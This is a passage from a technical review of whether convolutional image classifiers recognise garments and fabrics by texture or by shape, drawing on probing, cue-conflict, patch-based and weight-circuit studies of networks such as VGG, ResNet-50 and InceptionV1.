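Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Filter Banks for Texture Recognition, Description, and Segmentation*, controlled for size more carefully by pooling each layer with Fisher vectors and adjusting the number of clusters so that every layer gave the classifier the same number of values. Accuracy still rose with depth, by up to 32 percentage points in VGG-M, which has five convolutional layers, and by up to 48 in VGG-19, which has sixteen. The deepest convolutional layer did best on textures, materials, objects and scenes. The researchers conclude that very deep networks improve most in the last few layers, and VGG-19 matched the last convolutional layer of VGG-M only at its thirteenth. The number of values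 therefore can't explain the whole rise. But receptive fields also grow with depth, and recognising a texture with large elements may require a wider view.

The same study's SIFT results are a rough substitute for the missing untrained network. SIFT is a hand-designed descriptor that records edge directions in small patches. Pooled with Fisher vectors, it scored 58.6% on texture words, 59.8% on the Flickr materials, 70.8% on KTH-T2b and 54.9% on indoor scenes. All four figures are within about 2.5 points of those for relu3_3, roughly the middle of VGG-16. The comparison is loose because the pooling methods differ and Cimpoi and colleagues combined several image scales. Even so, a probe may need little more than good edge statistics to succeed halfway through a network. If SIFT grouped the same fabrics together as a middle layer did, the layer's grouping would be less remarkable.

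Some cloth textures are among the easiest to recognise. Classifiers using the last convolutional layers of VGG-M and VGG-19 were almost perfect on "knitted", "paisley", "chequered" and "waffled", which all describe regular patterns, and much worse on "blotchy", "smeared" and "stained". Recognising one of these regular patterns reveals little about what the surface is made of, since Cimpoi and colleagues found that a single texture word predicts a material poorly, though combinations of words do better.

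Lin and Maji also generated images that their classifiers score highly for a chosen word, much as feature visualisation does for a unit. The "dotted" image has dots of many sizes and colours, more varied than one would expect in a single photograph. The images for wood and water look typical of each. Lin and Maji discuss patterns that cloth can have more than kinds of cloth. They made a photograph of a face more "interlaced", and the interlacing followed the scale and orientation of the face. They also list "knitted" as a quality the method can add to an image. These results suggest that the classifiers had learned fairly flexible versions of these patterns, but generating an image that looks knitted does not show that the classifiers would reject a printed imitation of knitting.

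Relu5_3 gave the best recognition accuracy, but reconstructions from that layer alone did not produce good images. Lin and Maji observed that the upper layers discard colour. Earlier layers had to supply colour and fine structure. A late layer may therefore identify a pattern very well even though it has lost much of what makes denim look like denim. This is another reason to test black denim as well as blue when comparing neighbours in early and late layers.

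### Recognising objects without their layout

To generate textures, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge computed the Gram matrices of a photograph at several layers of VGG-19, then altered a noise image until its matrices matched. Matching only the first layer produced little more than structured noise. Matching layers up to pool4, the fourth pooling stage, produced natural textures almost indistinguishable from the originals. The method failed when the network had random weights, so the learned filters matter for producing a convincing texture, though this is not the same test as running a probe on an untrained network. The method also had trouble with very regular man-made patterns such as brick walls. Checks and herringbone might cause similar trouble, because their lines have to stay aligned over long distances.

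To test how much these supposed texture descriptions reveal about objects, the researchers then computed the Gram matrix of every photograph in the ImageNet training set at several layers. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to identify the object from the matrix. Accuracy on new photographs rose steadily with depth. At pool5, the last pooling stage, the classifier's top five answers included the right class 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the complete network on the same photographs.

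Lin and Maji obtained a similar result by training an orderless network from scratch on ImageNet. They built it by replacing the last stages of VGG-M with Gram pooling and a linear classifier. When both networks were trained on flipped and shifted copies of the photographs, the orderless network's top answer was wrong 37.1% of the time, compared with 39.6% for the ordinary VGG-M. With flipped copies alone, the gap widened to 38.7% against 46.4%. Because the orderless network discards position, it doesn't have to learn to recognise a cardigan in different parts of the photograph.

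These networks may recognise a cardigan by more than its knitting, because position on the final grid is only a small part of an object's shape. A unit in VGG-19's last convolutional layer can draw on a region 252 pixels wide, wider than the 224-pixel picture. It could respond to a whole collar with a row of buttons beneath it, and the Gram matrix would discard only the collar's position on a coarse grid. In the first layer, the same operation would discard the arrangement of the edges that make up the collar. An early Gram matrix therefore describes texture in the ordinary sense, while a late one is closer to a list of parts and which of them occur together.

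Gatys and colleagues saw this growth when they applied the method to an ordinary ImageNet photograph. It scrambled the overall scene but kept local arrangements intact, and matching more layers made the intact regions larger. They also noticed that some units in VGG-19 respond strongly only along the border of the picture, so even a Gram matrix retains some information about position.

InceptionV1 also discards position when it averages mixed5b, so its success with garments shows only that it can classify them without using a sleeve's position on the last grid. The activation vector can already encode the sleeve's shape.

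### Fabric at close range

The Flickr Material Database treats all fabric as a single material. In *Fine-grained material classification using micro-geometry and reflectance*, Kampouris, Zafeiriou and colleagues set out to tell fabrics apart. They took a small sensor into clothes shops and recorded more than 2,000 garments and fabrics. The sensor photographs a patch about 10 mm wide under four lights in turn. Software compares the four images to work out the surface's own colour and brightness, called albedo, and the direction each point faces, which gives the surface's relief.

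The fabric test used 1,266 samples of cotton, terrycloth, denim, fleece, nylon, polyester, silk, viscose and wool. The garment test used 1,204 samples from blouses, jackets, jeans, trousers, shirts and T-shirts. The researchers trained linear classifiers on features from VGG-M, with these percentages correct:

| Features from VGG-M | Fabric, ordinary images | Fabric, albedo and relief | Garment, ordinary images | Garment, albedo and relief |
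|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, as Fisher vectors | 66.5 | 76.1 | 55.7 | 57.1 |
| Fully connected | 44.0 | 50.5 | 40.0 | 50.5 |
| Both together | 71.7 | 79.6 | 61.2 | 64.6 |

The convolutional features reveal much more about fabric than the fully connected ones, which come later in the network. Some fabric information may be lost in the layers closer to the object prediction, but the two rows also differ in pooling and in the number of values, which could contribute to the gap. Cotton makes up 46% of the fabric samples, so always answering "cotton" would beat 44.0% if every sample counted equally.

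The garment results are more troubling for anyone using probes to find garment categories. The best classifier identified the garment correctly nearly two-thirds of the time from 10 mm patches, which show no sleeve, collar or outline. Always choosing the largest class would have been correct for 24% of samples. The classifier must have been using the cloth, because the patches showed hardly anything else. Kampouris and colleagues report that jeans were the only garment it recognised at a high rate, and they attribute this to denim. A probe that detects "jeans" from mixed5b could also be responding to denim. To find out, one would have to test it on corduroy trousers cut like jeans and on denim shirts.

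These close-ups also contain detail that an ordinary photograph lacks. If a jacket 70 cm long fills the height of a 224-pixel picture, each pixel covers about 3 mm, so the whole 10 mm patch is only about three pixels across. The classifiers in this study had 400 pixels across the same distance. Their accuracy shows what features trained on ImageNet can do when threads are visible. InceptionV1 can probably do less with a photograph of a person in a jacket.

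*Fabric Surface Characterization* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2020) presents CoMMonS, a collection of 6,912 microscope images of 24 fabric samples. An expert graded the samples by touch from 1 to 4 for fibre length, smoothness and "toweling", a kind of surface irregularity. The paper compares several ways of using networks pretrained on ImageNet. Its own design takes features from four levels of a ResNet, whereas the closest competing design uses only one.

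| Property and zoom setting | Four levels | One level |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre length, 50 | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| Smoothness, 50 | 59.0 | 56.9 |
| Toweling, 50 | 56.3 | 51.4 |
| Fibre length, 200 | 54.6 | 50.1 |
| Smoothness, 200 | 51.2 | 50.7 |
| Toweling, 200 | 47.3 | 45.1 |

The four-level design did better every time, which fits the idea that earlier levels keep surface detail that the last one loses. However, the evidence is weak because Hu and colleagues do not give scores for the individual levels, and they trained both designs on the fabric images, so neither tests only what the network learned from ImageNet. When they pooled VGG-M features with Fisher vectors instead, the average at the lower zoom was within a point of the four-level design's for both fibre length and toweling.

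Shuffled labels would also be useful for CoMMonS, because its test images show new places on the same 24 samples used in training. A classifier could therefore identify the sample and output its grade without measuring smoothness. KTH-T2b avoids this problem by using one physical sample of each material for training and the others for testing. The CoMMonS scores are modest even with this possible advantage, so such fine differences between fabrics seem hard to read from these networks.

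### Measuring groups directly

A probe searches a layer for any useful direction, but the neighbourhood claim depends on ordinary distances. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, measured distances without training a probe. They computed Gram matrices for the 5,640 photographs for the 47 texture words, using five layers in each of 12 networks. A clustering algorithm then sorted the photographs into 47 groups by the distances between their matrices, without using the labels.

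To compare groups with labels, the researchers used mutual information, which measures how much knowing a photograph's group reduces uncertainty about its label:

MI = Σ p(x, y) × log₂[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))], summed over all labels x and groups y

The result would be log₂ 47, or about 5.5 bits, if every group matched one texture word exactly, and zero if groups and labels were unrelated. The best layers reached about 2.7 bits, which is as informative as narrowing 47 equally likely words down to seven. For most networks, the figure rose with depth and was highest in the last of the five layers.

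Textures therefore do form groups in these networks, but much looser ones than the probes' accuracy might suggest. Regular patterns may form tight groups while vague ones like "blotchy" scatter, so the average does not show how tightly "knitted" or "lacelike" photographs group. The upward trend also goes against a simple version of the neighbourhood claim, under which grouping by texture would peak in the middle of the network and then decline.

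The study covers less of the Inception family than its list of networks suggests. The five layers it used from Inception-v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, all come before the first mixed layer, so none corresponds to mixed4b or mixed5b.

The study's main purpose was to compare texture grouping with Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks for how well a network predicts brain activity and behaviour in object recognition. De Paolis and colleagues found no significant correlation between a network's best mutual information and any of seven Brain-Score measures, with coefficients ranging from −0.03 to −0.26. With only 12 networks, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.58 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Five of the networks are ResNets, which makes the effective sample even smaller. Even so, the result gives no reason to assume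 that a network that recognises garments in a more brain-like way also groups fabrics as people do.

### Readable information may not be used

An invented layer with two units shows how a probe and a neighbour count can disagree:

| Garment | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Denim jacket | 1 | 10 |
| Denim skirt | 1 | 0 |
| Leather jacket | 0 | 10 |
| Leather skirt | 0 | 0 |

A probe can read the fabric perfectly from unit 1. But the denim jacket is at a distance of 1 from the leather jacket and 10 from the denim skirt, so its nearest neighbour shares its garment category rather than its fabric. If this layer were mixed4b, a fabric probe would score 100% even though the claim that patches of the same fabric lie close together and apart from other fabrics was false. A poor score would be more informative, because if the claim were true, a probe with enough training photographs should usually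 be able to separate the fabrics.

The composition claim depends on how the next layer uses unit 1. A later unit with a weight of 0 for unit 1 and 1 for unit 2 would respond to jackets whatever their fabric. If every later unit had a weight of 0 for unit 1, a probe could still read the fabric from this layer, but the fabric would not affect the network's answer. A probe's weights can't be used to check this, because the network never uses them.

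In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) estimated how many units in a network encode shape and how many encode texture. They used pairs of images that share one property, such as two objects with the same shape but different surfaces. If a unit's responses to the two images tend to rise and fall together across pairs, it adds to the total for the shared property. Networks with more layers had more shape units. BagNets, which see only small patches of an image, had more texture units than shape units. Networks with more shape units also tended to rely more on shape when classifying images.

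A network can have shape units without relying on them. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when an image's texture and shape conflict. De Paolis and colleagues review later work by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) and by Islam and colleagues, and conclude that both kinds of information coexist in the layers and that the preference for texture arises mainly at the final decision. Information about a garment's outline can therefore be readable from the network's layers but have little effect on its classification.

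Shape is the information neglected in this example, so the example does not suggest that garment features are insensitive to texture. If anything, a final decision that favours texture makes it more plausible that knitting contributes to the "cardigan" score. But the preference for texture could depend on texture information in the last layers without involving the particular texture units of mixed4b.

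## Changing the texture in the image

A network's layers can contain readable information about knitting even if knitting has no effect on whether the network classifies an image as "cardigan". To find out what does affect the classification, researchers give the object in a photograph a mismatched texture, smooth its surface away or cut its outline into pieces, and check whether the predicted class changes. The results limit how much garment categories can depend on fabric texture. If a network still recognised cardigans without any surface detail, the texture units in its middle layers could not matter much to that category.

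The evidence is disputed, and two of the main papers have opposite titles. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as texture, which is especially hard to settle for clothes.

### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested how convolutional neural networks (CNNs) classify images with the shape of one category and the texture of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, all of which four networks had classified correctly. They combined the objects with the textures by style transfer, which keeps the layout of one photograph while matching the Gram matrices of another. ResNet-50 classified one resulting image, a cat with elephant skin, as an Indian elephant.

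The researchers made five images for each pairing of 16 shape categories with 16 texture categories, or 1,280 in all. They left out the 80 in which the two categories were the same. The score counts only answers that match one of the two sources:

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| Who or what classified the images | Shape answers, % | Texture answers, % |
|---|---|---|
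| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

InceptionV1 therefore chose the texture's category about twice as often as the shape's. But none of the 16 categories was a garment, so applying this result to clothing is an inference. The categories were animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), vehicles (car, truck, boat, bicycle and aeroplane) and household objects (chair, clock, knife, bottle, oven and keyboard).

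The inference is also shaky because each texture in the experiment belongs to one category. Elephant skin suggests only the elephant category on the list, but most fabrics are less specific. Denim might suggest jeans to a network trained on ImageNet, but wool could belong to a cardigan, a sock or a blanket, and plain cotton could belong to almost anything. A preference for texture can only help a network distinguish garments if their textures differ.

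### Recognising objects from small patches

Classifiers may rely on texture because small local patterns are usually enough to classify ImageNet images. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested this with BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can only use small patches. They replaced most of the 3 by 3 windows with 1 by 1 windows, so that no unit's receptive field is wider than 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version. A BagNet scores every patch for every class and averages the scores over the image, so it can't use the patches' relative positions.

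The accuracies below are from Geirhos and colleagues, who tested the BagNets alongside an ordinary ResNet-50. They measure how often the right class was among the model's top five. The third column shows how much of a 70 cm jacket each patch would cover if the jacket filled the height of the picture.

| Network | Patch width, pixels | Width on the jacket | Top-five accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
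| BagNet-9 | 9 | 3 cm | 70.0 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 5 cm | 80.3 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 10 cm | 86.4 |
| ResNet-50 | whole picture | whole jacket | 92.9 |

A network can thus do well on ImageNet without access to an object's outline. However, a 10 cm patch of a jacket can contain local shapes such as a button, a pocket corner or the point of a collar. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets identify the class "groom" mainly by the transition from suit to neck, which is a very local clothing cue but an edge between two surfaces rather than a texture. Both BagNet-33 and VGG-16 also misclassified a miniskirt as a book jacket, apparently because of prominent lettering in the photograph.

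BagNets show what a network can do with small patches, but an ordinary network may work differently. In one comparison of the two, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with the texture-generating method of Gatys and colleagues, which destroys the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also covered several parts of a photograph, first one at a time and then together. In a BagNet, the separate effects on a class score add up exactly to the combined effect if the parts are far enough apart. In VGG-16 they nearly added up for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks combined distant parts more. Brendel and Bethge did not test InceptionV1, so it is uncertain how closely it resembles a BagNet.

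### The effect of training

These networks' preference for texture depends on the images they are trained on. Geirhos and colleagues redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the redrawn images gave the shape's category in 81% of the answers that matched either shape or texture, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs.

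Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the cause of texture bias in ordinary training. They first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture indicated different classes, with either shape or texture as the correct label. The networks learned shape about as easily as texture. The cleanest comparison used large letters made of small copies of another letter, so the two cues differed only in scale. AlexNet learned to identify the large letters faster and from fewer examples than the small ones.

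Hermann and colleagues then tested data augmentation, which alters training photographs at random to add variety. A standard step is to crop each photograph to between 8% and 100% of its area and enlarge the crop. An 8% crop from the front of a cardigan could show only knitting but would still be labelled "cardigan", so the network would be trained to give that answer from the knitting alone. When they cropped around the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape share rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. It also rose in the three other networks they tested, including Inception-ResNet v2, a later relative of InceptionV1.

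Changes to colour and sharpness had a further effect. The table shows results for a ResNet-50, with each change added to the ones above it. The match columns give the percentage of all conflict images that the network assigned to each source's category, and the last column gives its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Training | Shape share | Shape match | Texture match | ImageNet accuracy |
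|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 |
| + stronger augmentation | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 |
| + longer training | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 |

The two match columns show that, with standard training, the network gave neither source's category for about 40% of the images. A shape share of 19.5% therefore does not mean that the network recognised the texture in the other 80%.

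The type of network mattered less than the augmentation. Replacing convolution with attention, which lets a unit weight its inputs by content as well as position, lowered the shape share only from 23.2% to 20.2%. The networks that classified mainly by texture also retained shape information. A probe on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape in 77.9% of conflict images and the texture in 65.6%. On ResNet-50's last convolutional output, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture.

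Two networks of the same design could rely on knitted texture to very different degrees when classifying clothing, so a result about cardigans from one trained copy of InceptionV1 might not hold for a copy trained on differently cropped images.

### Objections to cue conflict

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the original experiment.

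The texture images also supply colour and pieces of shape, so a boat drawn in "chair texture" contains recognisable bits of chair. Geirhos and colleagues used photographs of many bottles side by side as the texture for "bottle", reasoning that a crowd of objects has roughly uniform statistics. But each bottle still has its own neck and shoulders, and a network that classifies the image as "bottle" may be responding to those.

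Second, style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, while the shape appears only once. These networks combine evidence from every position, so the texture contributes more evidence than the shape. A control in the original study supports this objection. When Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks' preference for texture was weaker, though the researchers found those images harder to interpret.

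The third objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which could have nudged them towards judging by shape. This might exaggerate the gap between people and networks, but it cannot explain the networks' classifications.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that many of the images are hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, instead of only the 16 categories, their top answer matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. People also agreed poorly with one another about the textures. Kim and colleagues also object to the score because a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape share as one that gets 80% and 20%.

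These are good reasons not to treat 68.8% as a measure of how much InceptionV1 depends on texture. The experiment still shows that local evidence, including colour and small parts, often outweighs an object's outline when the two disagree. They seldom disagree in photographs of clothes, because a cardigan usually has both the knit and the shape typical of cardigans.

### Removing one cue at a time

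Burgert and colleagues propose measuring how much a network relies on each cue instead of which cue it prefers. They weaken one cue in ordinary photographs and record how much accuracy the network loses. Their 800 photographs follow the earlier design and cover 16 everyday categories, which again include no garments.

Cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces suppressed overall shape. Doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid suppressed local shape. A bilateral filter suppressed texture by averaging neighbouring pixels, giving less weight to those of a very different colour so that strong edges survived. Twenty people classified the same images, this time by clicking on category names instead of icons.

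The table gives relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals. The newer ResNet-50 recipe uses more varied augmentation and longer training. ConvNeXt is a more recent convolutional design.

| | Texture suppressed | Overall shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Accuracy on originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.795 | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.954 |
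| ResNet-50, newer recipe | 0.867 | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.931 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.910 | 0.938 | 0.606 | 0.934 |
| People | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.969 |

The standard ResNet-50 classified about 76% of the photographs correctly when smoothing suppressed their texture, compared with 95% of the originals. The 76% is its relative accuracy on the smoothed photographs (0.795) multiplied by its accuracy on the originals (0.954). The supplement labels the same figures as plain accuracies, which would make the accuracy on smoothed photographs 79.5%. That reading is unlikely, because people would then have recognised 99.9% of the grey photographs but only 96.9% of the same photographs in colour.

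Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The fall to 0.276 is large, but smoothing the texture hurt performance slightly more than shuffling the picture into nine pieces did. Even by these figures, then, texture matters at least as much as the overall outline.

The treatments also differ in strength. By the researchers' own measures, a nearly identical filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. The first column therefore shows results for photographs that have lost about half their texture, and a network might do much worse if all of it were removed.

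Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. To check their effect, the researchers laid the grid lines from a shuffled picture over the unshuffled original. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.540 on pictures with the lines alone and 0.069 on shuffled pictures. The lines alone accounted for about half of the loss, although they also interrupt some real contours. ConvNeXtV2, a successor to ConvNeXt, scored 0.911 with the lines and 0.347 with the shuffle, so the lines mattered much less for that network.

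Burgert and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They say the three cues are not fully separable, each treatment reduces its target cue without removing it, and shuffling and filtering can leave artefacts. Some newer networks may also have an advantage because their training included similar alterations. The brief exposures and small set of categories used to test people may not reflect everyday vision.

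The balance also depends on what a network has learned to classify. When the researchers trained ResNet-50 on aerial and satellite images, smoothing the texture hurt classification much more than it did for everyday photographs. Many of the aerial categories, such as farmland, consist mostly of texture when seen from above. A network trained to classify fabrics would presumably also be sensitive to smoothing, though one trained to classify garments might not be.

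### A reply that matches the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, address the unequal strength of the treatments. A network may lose more accuracy under shuffling simply because shuffling destroys more of the information that distinguishes the categories. They estimate that loss without using any of the networks under test. They describe each picture by hand-designed measurements of its detail at several scales, then calculate how well those measurements separate the 16 categories:

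J = scatter between categories / scatter within categories

damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

If J is 2.0 for the originals and 1.5 after blurring, the damage is 0.25. The researchers then compare blurring with a shape treatment that does the same estimated damage. Blurring reduced accuracy more in all five convolutional networks they tested. They conclude that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

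Matching the damage is a clear improvement, but Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with a distortion that bends the picture smoothly, which avoids artificial edges. Bending may also leave most local shapes, such as a collar, recognisable. If networks depend mainly on local shape, they should cope with bending much better than with shuffling. The gentler distortion could therefore partly explain the reversal.

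Blurring also removes more than texture. It reduced one of the study's two measures of shape to 57% of its original value, and it can erase a small button along with the weave around it. The damage estimate is also less reliable because the researchers fitted the measurements to the same 800 photographs they used as the undamaged reference. Some of the original separation may be specific to those photographs, and almost any alteration would reduce that part.

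Together, the experiments suggest that local detail matters more than the overall outline, at least for convolutional networks with standard training. They do not establish how much of that detail is texture and how much is local shape.

### Whether a seam is texture or shape

What counts as texture in clothes depends heavily on the definition. Geirhos and colleagues follow the usual one, under which a dress covered in large printed flowers has texture, as does a crowd of bottles. Kim and colleagues require a pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes, such as a dishrag's. The flowers would not qualify, because a small patch might contain only part of a petal. Burgert and colleagues count fine surface detail as texture and structural contours as shape, so a seam could be both, because its stitches are fine detail that follows a contour.

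The treatments instead separate texture from other features by size and contrast. On the 70 cm jacket, a piece from the 6 by 6 grid is about 12 cm wide, and one from the 3 by 3 grid is about 23 cm wide. The last two columns of the table below are predictions based on these sizes, not measurements.

| Detail | Size in the picture | 6 by 6 shuffle | Bilateral filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads of a fine weave | under 1 pixel | already lost | already lost |
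| Knitted ribs 1 cm wide | 3 pixels | intact inside each piece | mostly smoothed away |
| Long seam in matching thread | about 1 pixel wide | cut into short lengths | mostly smoothed away |
| Button 2 cm wide | 6 pixels | usually whole, but moved | survives if it contrasts strongly |
| Printed flower 20 cm wide | 64 pixels | cut apart | outline survives |

The labels can be misleading. The seam is a local shape on most definitions, but the filter meant to suppress texture would probably erase it. If a network recognised a dress by its large floral print, shuffling would prevent this, and the result would count as a loss of local shape even if one considered the print a texture.

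A fine weave is already lost at this scale, so these experiments can test how much a network relies on ribbing, stripes or the sheen of velvet, but not how much it relies on the thread structure that a tailor would use to identify a cloth.

### Clothing among the classes

The supplement to the 2025 study repeats the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which do include garments. On average, the network kept 62% of its accuracy on a class when texture was suppressed and 24% when local shape was suppressed. In 88% of classes, it relied more on local shape than on texture.

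The supplement lists bath towel among the classes with unusually high reliance on texture, which makes sense for a plain rectangle of looped cloth. It lists tank suit, a one-piece swimsuit, among those that rely unusually heavily on colour. It gives no separate figures for these classes, and its examples don't include cardigan, jeans or velvet. Knitwear could still be among the 12% of classes that depend more on texture.

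*Explorations in Texture Learning* (Hoak and McDaniel, 2024) provides more direct evidence about cloth. Hoak and McDaniel ran a standard ResNet-50 on the texture photographs that Cimpoi and colleagues had collected and recorded which ImageNet class it predicted for each. The network had no "knitted" or "lacelike" class, so it could only predict objects. The table gives the three most frequent predictions for each of several textures that cloth can have.

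| Texture word | Most frequent answer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knitted | dishrag, 33.1% | wool, 23.9% | cardigan, 18.8% |
| Polka-dotted | bib, 24.7% | Windsor tie, 12.5% | wallet, 8.9% |
| Paisley | velvet, 22.3% | wool, 11.2% | shower curtain, 10.3% |
| Frilly | head cabbage, 20.9% | hoopskirt, 10.5% | velvet, 6.9% |
| Lacelike | handkerchief, 19.1% | velvet, 11.9% | stole, 10.8% |
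| Woven | hamper, 17.5% | velvet, 15.6% | dishrag, 10.0% |

The network assigned about three-quarters of the knitted photographs to just three classes, all of which are often knitted. ResNet-152, a deeper network, favoured the same three classes in the same order. Knitting therefore seems to count as evidence for "cardigan", and even more for "dishrag". To tell the two apart, a network would need other features, such as buttons, a neckline or the shape of a sleeve. This is roughly what one would expect if garment features combine texture with local shape.

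However, the photographs show more than texture. Some labelled "knitted" may include part of an actual cardigan, and a visible buttonhole could have produced the answer. Repeating the test with the photographs cropped to plain knitting would show whether the 18.8% persists.

The link between polka dots and bibs seems to be an accident of the training data. Hoak and McDaniel looked through some of ImageNet's bib photographs and easily found several with dots. A pattern can therefore become evidence for a garment even if it doesn't indicate the garment's material.

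"Velvet" is among the top three answers for 19 of the 47 texture words, including "marbled", "porous" and "stratified", for which the most frequent answer was "cliff". The network may be using "velvet" for almost any close-up of a surface that fills the frame. If so, its frequent use of "velvet" for lace and paisley is poor evidence that it recognises them as cloth.

Clothes would allow a cleaner test than style transfer, because a tailor can make the same garment in different fabrics. A researcher could photograph one cardigan pattern in wool knit, fleece and denim, on the same person in the same pose, and compare the classifier's "cardigan" scores. The garment's shape would vary slightly with the fabric, but the background texture would not change. A large drop in score from wool to fleece would show that the "cardigan" score depends on the knit texture.

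## Tracing connections from texture units to later ones

Altering a photograph can show that knitted texture raises the "cardigan" score, but not which units are responsible. The composition claim requires late garment features to draw substantially on earlier texture features, and the network's weights are more direct evidence of whether they do.

### What the weights reveal about a unit

In a convolutional layer, each pair of an earlier and a later unit has its own small grid of weights, with one weight for each position in the later unit's window. Where the weight is positive, activity in the earlier unit excites the later one. Where it is negative, it inhibits it. Suppose a "cardigan front" unit has a window only three positions wide, a constant of −1 and these invented weights:

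| Earlier unit | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knitting | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Buttons | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Woven cotton | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If every earlier unit is either on (1) or off (0), a cardigan with knitting on both sides and buttons in the centre scores 1 + 1 + 2 − 1 = 3. A pullover, with knitting in all three places, scores 1. A buttoned cotton shirt scores 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, which the network replaces with zero. Without the negative weights, the shirt would score as high as the pullover. If the buttons are at the left edge and knitting fills the other two places, the score is 0, so the score depends on where the features are as well as which ones are present.

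Olah and colleagues found similar layouts in InceptionV1. Some units in mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels and take much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. When the earlier and later detectors prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the 5 by 5 grid trace the curve. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the later unit all along that curve. A car unit in mixed4c has a coarser layout, in which window detectors excite it at the top and wheel detectors excite it at the bottom.

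A unit can have thousands of incoming weights, so researchers usually examine only the largest. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that this leaves out many small weights, and that they don't know how much these matter. The spatial layout of weights is also harder to interpret in the last layers. *Weight Banding* documents horizontal stripes in the last convolutional layers' weights in common networks that pool before their fully connected layers. In mixed5b, such stripes could hide a weight pattern that places a collar above buttons.

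InceptionV1 also has bottlenecks. Before a 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 convolution, a 1 by 1 convolution usually squeezes the previous layer's units into a much smaller number. These bottleneck units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers skip over them by multiplying the two sets of weights:

expanded weight from i to j at (x, y) = Σ w(i to k) × w(k to j at (x, y)), summed over the bottleneck units k

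Researchers can use the same multiplication to connect units several layers apart. It ignores the step between layers that replaces negative totals with zero, which is sometimes a serious omission. Let L and R be the amounts of fine detail to the left and right of a point, and suppose that a boundary unit adds up two earlier detectors:

boundary = max(0, L − R) + max(0, R − L)

A sharply focused sweater on the left and a blurred wall on the right might give L = 5 and R = 1, so the boundary unit's activation is 4. Swapping the sides also gives 4. But the expanded weight for L is 1 − 1 = 0, and the weight for R is also 0. Someone who looked only at expanded weights would wrongly conclude that the unit ignores fine detail, which is the only thing it depends on. Voss and colleagues report this kind of cancellation for a real boundary detector in mixed3b. An expanded weight of zero between a knitting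 unit and a cardigan unit would therefore not refute the composition claim.

### From fur to dog heads

The best documented texture circuit involves fur. Mixed3a has units that the Circuits researchers call fur precursors. In mixed3b, "oriented fur detectors" respond to places where fur parts, like the parting in a person's hair. The weights combine the precursors so that the fur converges in a particular way.

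Here a later texture unit draws on earlier ones and depends on how their responses are arranged in the image. Averaging those responses over the whole image would lose the parting. A comparable unit for clothes might respond to ribbing that fans out from a neckline or to gathers that meet at a waistband, but nobody appears to have described one.

The interpretation of the fur weights is persuasive but less well tested than that of the curve weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built artificial curve detectors by setting the weights by hand, based on their account of how the natural ones work. The artificial units responded much like the natural ones to synthetic curves over a range of radii and orientations. If the researchers had misunderstood the mechanism, the artificial units would probably not have matched the natural ones. No equivalent reconstruction of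 the fur detectors seems to have been published.

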